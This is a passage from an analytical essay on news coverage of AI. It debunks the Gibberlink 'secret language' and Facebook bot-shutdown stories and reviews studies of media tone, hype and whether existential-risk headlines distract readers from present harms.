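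A similar story spread in February 2025 through a video of two voice assistants arranging a hotel booking. They switched from English to a series of electronic sounds once they detected that they were both AI. The headline of Sportskeeda's *What is Gibberlink Mode* (2025) called the sounds AI's "secret" language, and the article reported over 5.8 million views for a single post of the video.

Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, two software engineers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, built the demonstration at a London hackathon, and the assistants invented no part of it. A forum post titled *Gibberlink* explains that they gave each assistant a tool and told it to use the tool once it realised that the other speaker was an AI and that speaker had agreed to switch. The sounds came from GGWave, an open-source program that encodes data as audio, so anyone with the software could decode them.

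Reporting had improved in some respects. In 2017 IFLScience had written about the plug being pulled on Facebook's experiment. Its 2025 article, *Watch two AIs realize they are not talking to humans*, still referred to "their own language" in the headline, but it named the protocol and explained that people had set up the two agents for their roles. TechCrunch interviewed both creators for *GibberLink lets AI agents call each other in robo-language* (2025). Their claims were easier to check than those of Facebook's researchers had been, because they had published their code and wanted the attention. ElevenLabs, the voice-AI company that co-hosted the hackathon, promoted the project as "hyper-efficient" in *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation*.

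## What studies of news coverage and readers show

The Facebook story is one case, and perhaps an unusual one. Researchers use content analysis to find out what AI reporting is normally like, systematically coding many news items for topic, tone, sources or framing. Lipton had no data of this kind when he wrote about an epidemic in 2017.

### How alarmist is AI coverage?

Less than five months after Schwartz's article appeared, Brennen and Nielsen published *An Industry-Led Debate*, an analysis of eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018).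 Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand.

Industry supplied 33% of the individual sources in the coverage, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. The press release described this as a third of all articles being "based on industry sources", which is a different claim. The release also reported that 12% of articles mentioned Elon Musk. That fits Schwartz's picture of commentators relying on Musk's remarks, although articles may also mention him because he runs companies that use AI. Brennen cited cuts in specialist science and technology reporting as the background to this coverage. The explanation resembles McNeil's point about pay, but counts of articles and sources cannot show that the cuts were the cause.

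Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, later used these figures to answer Lipton in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He quoted Lipton's remarks from The Guardian and noted that many technologists privately complain of relentless negativity and an obsession with killer robots. Nielsen replied that such articles exist but are not typical, and that most coverage follows the industry's lead, is generally positive and often takes claims about the technology at face value. Researchers in Canada had likewise found that the press treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. Nielsen also cited a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who found that reporting had increased strongly, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

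Nielsen's evidence is a better answer to the technologists than to Lipton, who had not complained that the press was hostile. The people he criticized in 2017 included optimists who predicted the Singularity, and a newspaper that repeats a company's inflated claims also misinforms its readers. The evidence therefore supports Lipton's complaint about exaggeration, but it casts doubt on the impression, easily formed from the Facebook case, that the exaggeration is mostly frightening.

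Other studies also suggest that fear did not dominate coverage. Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, used software that scores how positive or negative a text is, and found no support for the claim that the news media were biased against AI. *Contending Frames*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares four common ways of presenting AI. "Killer Robots" had once been almost as common as "Competition" but had become the rarest of the four. "Economic Gold Rush" peaked in 2018 and was still the second most common. If threat stories came first, as CSET suggests, Lipton may have formed his view while they were still prominent.

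Pictures follow a similar pattern, at least in Germany. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images that six print outlets published in 2019 and 2022–23, and found that people appeared more prominently than robots.

Specialists nevertheless felt that the press sensationalised their work. For *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (2020), Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick interviewed 18 academics in Britain and Canada who used AI to study public health. Thirteen discussed hype, which they said exaggerated both the benefits of AI and the prospect of robots replacing doctors. Some also blamed companies and computer scientists, and one suspected researchers of calling their work AI to attract money. Samuel and colleagues also examined 90 newspaper articles from the year to July 2019 and found sensationalism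 there too. The interviewees were volunteers and only 11 of the articles were Canadian, so this pilot study does not measure the press as a whole.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

Most of the studies Nielsen cited predate the surge of interest in generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found more cautious coverage in three leading US dailies, which emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. The New York Times was the most critical of the three, according to a summary from Corvinus University.

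Articles were more positive in tone when they quoted only developers or vendors discussing their own products. This matches Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about the feature on a grading tool. It does not prove that adding an independent source would change an article's tone, because short product announcements may both be positive in tone and quote few sources.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their search for AI found 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024. They kept the 8,924 in which AI was a central topic and drew 4,000 of the rest for comparison. Two language models then summarised each article's moral in a sentence and a few keywords, and classified its tone as negative, neutral or positive.

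North American articles about AI stood out for their morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed. Piper and Pearman estimated that about 33% of these articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But the North American comparison articles were even more negative, at about 41%. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. They concluded that most of the caution reflects a general tendency in North American journalism rather than a particular worry about AI.

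The adjustment for tone may remove too much. A warning about AI is likely to make an article's tone negative, so correcting for tone also removes some real concern about AI. The two models also agreed only weakly to moderately on which keywords were most common. English-language outlets in China or the Middle East may differ from what most people there read. However, Piper and Pearman cite a 2025 comparison of 12 countries by Ittefaq and colleagues that also found North American coverage relatively negative.

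João Magalhães and Rik Smit doubt that "hype" is the right word for newspapers' coverage of AI. They studied The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argued that presenting AI as inevitable served the large technology companies, much as Naughton had argued in 2019. He also thought the papers should have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance", a political judgement that readers need not share to accept the findings.

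The uncritical coverage that Nielsen described persists. The researcher Felix Simon said that journalists still tend to take developers' claims at face value, according to Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) describes the Danish coverage as mostly positive, though not uncritical.

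### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers sampled. British outlets in 2018 were covering many product launches, while American papers after 2022 were covering a technology that millions of people had started to use. The outlets' politics also matter. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a study of 7,840 articles from May 2019 to May 2021 that found liberal outlets more negative about AI than conservative ones. A sample drawn largely from The New York Times will therefore differ from one drawn from business papers.

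The findings also depend on how much of each article the researchers analyse. Samuel and colleagues concentrated on the wording of headlines and opening paragraphs, citing research that more than 40% of readers read only the headline. This is a good way to study what most people see, but it can make an article look more dramatic than it is. For example, Digital Journal's story about the Facebook bots mentioned a shutdown only in its headline.

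Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. Software that counts emotional words would probably give McKay's correction of the Facebook story, which mentions panic and shutting down, a score similar to those of the articles it corrected. Lipton's claim was about false and inflated statements. To test it, researchers would have to compare a random sample of articles with the research or products they describe. Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist came from this kind of checking, but neither it nor the studies of tone, topic and sources show how common false or inflated statements are.

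### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Lipton also claimed that talk of sentient machines leaves people unaware of concrete problems such as discrimination and job losses. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues something similar about what she calls the "AI panic". According to Nielsen, Weiss-Blatt documents journalism that emphasizes possible human extinction and so diverts attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water.

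*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this kind of argument into three claims that must all be true: the supposed effect exists, talk of existential risk caused it, and it draws effort away from present harms. Critics say, for example, that such talk increases investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and worries about extinction grew as development accelerated. The paper accepts that warnings could distract if they are very abstract and explicitly play down current harms.

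Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each person in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risk, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines each group read would differ only in content.

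Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they increased ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

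| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

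Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values in brackets because they were testing many hypotheses. A low value means that chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference. Six of the seven effects are positive, and the only clear one is an increase, so alarm about one kind of risk may spread to others. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. It did not recur in the third experiment, but the two results are not strictly comparable, because the third included no British participants and asked people to rate several statements about each type of outcome rather than one.

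Whatever they had read, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make readers dismiss bias or job losses. However, distraction could also mean spending less time on a subject while still thinking it serious. Ratings made straight after reading do not measure that, or the effect of seeing such headlines every week for years. The headlines were warnings in a sober newspaper style, so the experiments did not test false stories like the one about Facebook. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title.

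Events in 2023 provide a rougher check on the argument that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. Such warnings multiplied that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and an open letter called for a pause in training the most advanced systems. In the following months, Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose. In August the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, $1.33 million over three years, more than any of its earlier grants to the group. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. But the organisers said other international and national bodies were better placed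 to handle present harms.

None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings, because ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything about AI. Officials and funders may also respond differently from newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves open the effects on institutions, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms. Weiss-Blatt could therefore be right about what newspapers and governments choose to discuss, even if readers still care about present harms.

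Experiments of this kind are a small part of the research. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news media.

### Did inflated expectations hold the field back?

Schwartz also reported the fear that unrealistic expectations could slow the field's progress and hinder responsible use of the technology. The field did not stall, and ChatGPT attracted new interest and investment after it appeared at the end of 2022. That does not prove the earlier hype was harmless, because nobody can know how the field would have developed without it. Hype may even have helped. Samuel and colleagues describe sociological research that treats hype as part of innovation, because an attractive picture of the future secures funding in the present. Lipton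 had made a similar point in 2017.

Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref (2026), in *The guarded engagement loop*, suggest one way alarming coverage could do harm. People who have heard mainly about AI's risks may tell a chatbot little and give up after one poor answer. They then get worse results, which confirm their distrust. Syharat and colleagues offer this as a theory for others to test. Uncritical coverage could cause the opposite problem by leading people to rely on tools that don't work.

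Later progress makes some of the older criticism look different. In a separate qualitative analysis that Nielsen quotes, Brennen's team suggested that British reporting led readers to expect technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". This was absurd as a description of the AI running shoes of 2018, but much less absurd as an expectation about the following decade.

The Facebook story claimed that engineers became frightened and shut down a system that was escaping their control. Whether that was true depends on what happened in one laboratory in 2017, not on what later systems can do. Some readers may have correctly concluded from the story that AI would soon become far more capable, but two programs repeating "to me" while dividing up hats and balls were not good evidence for that conclusion.
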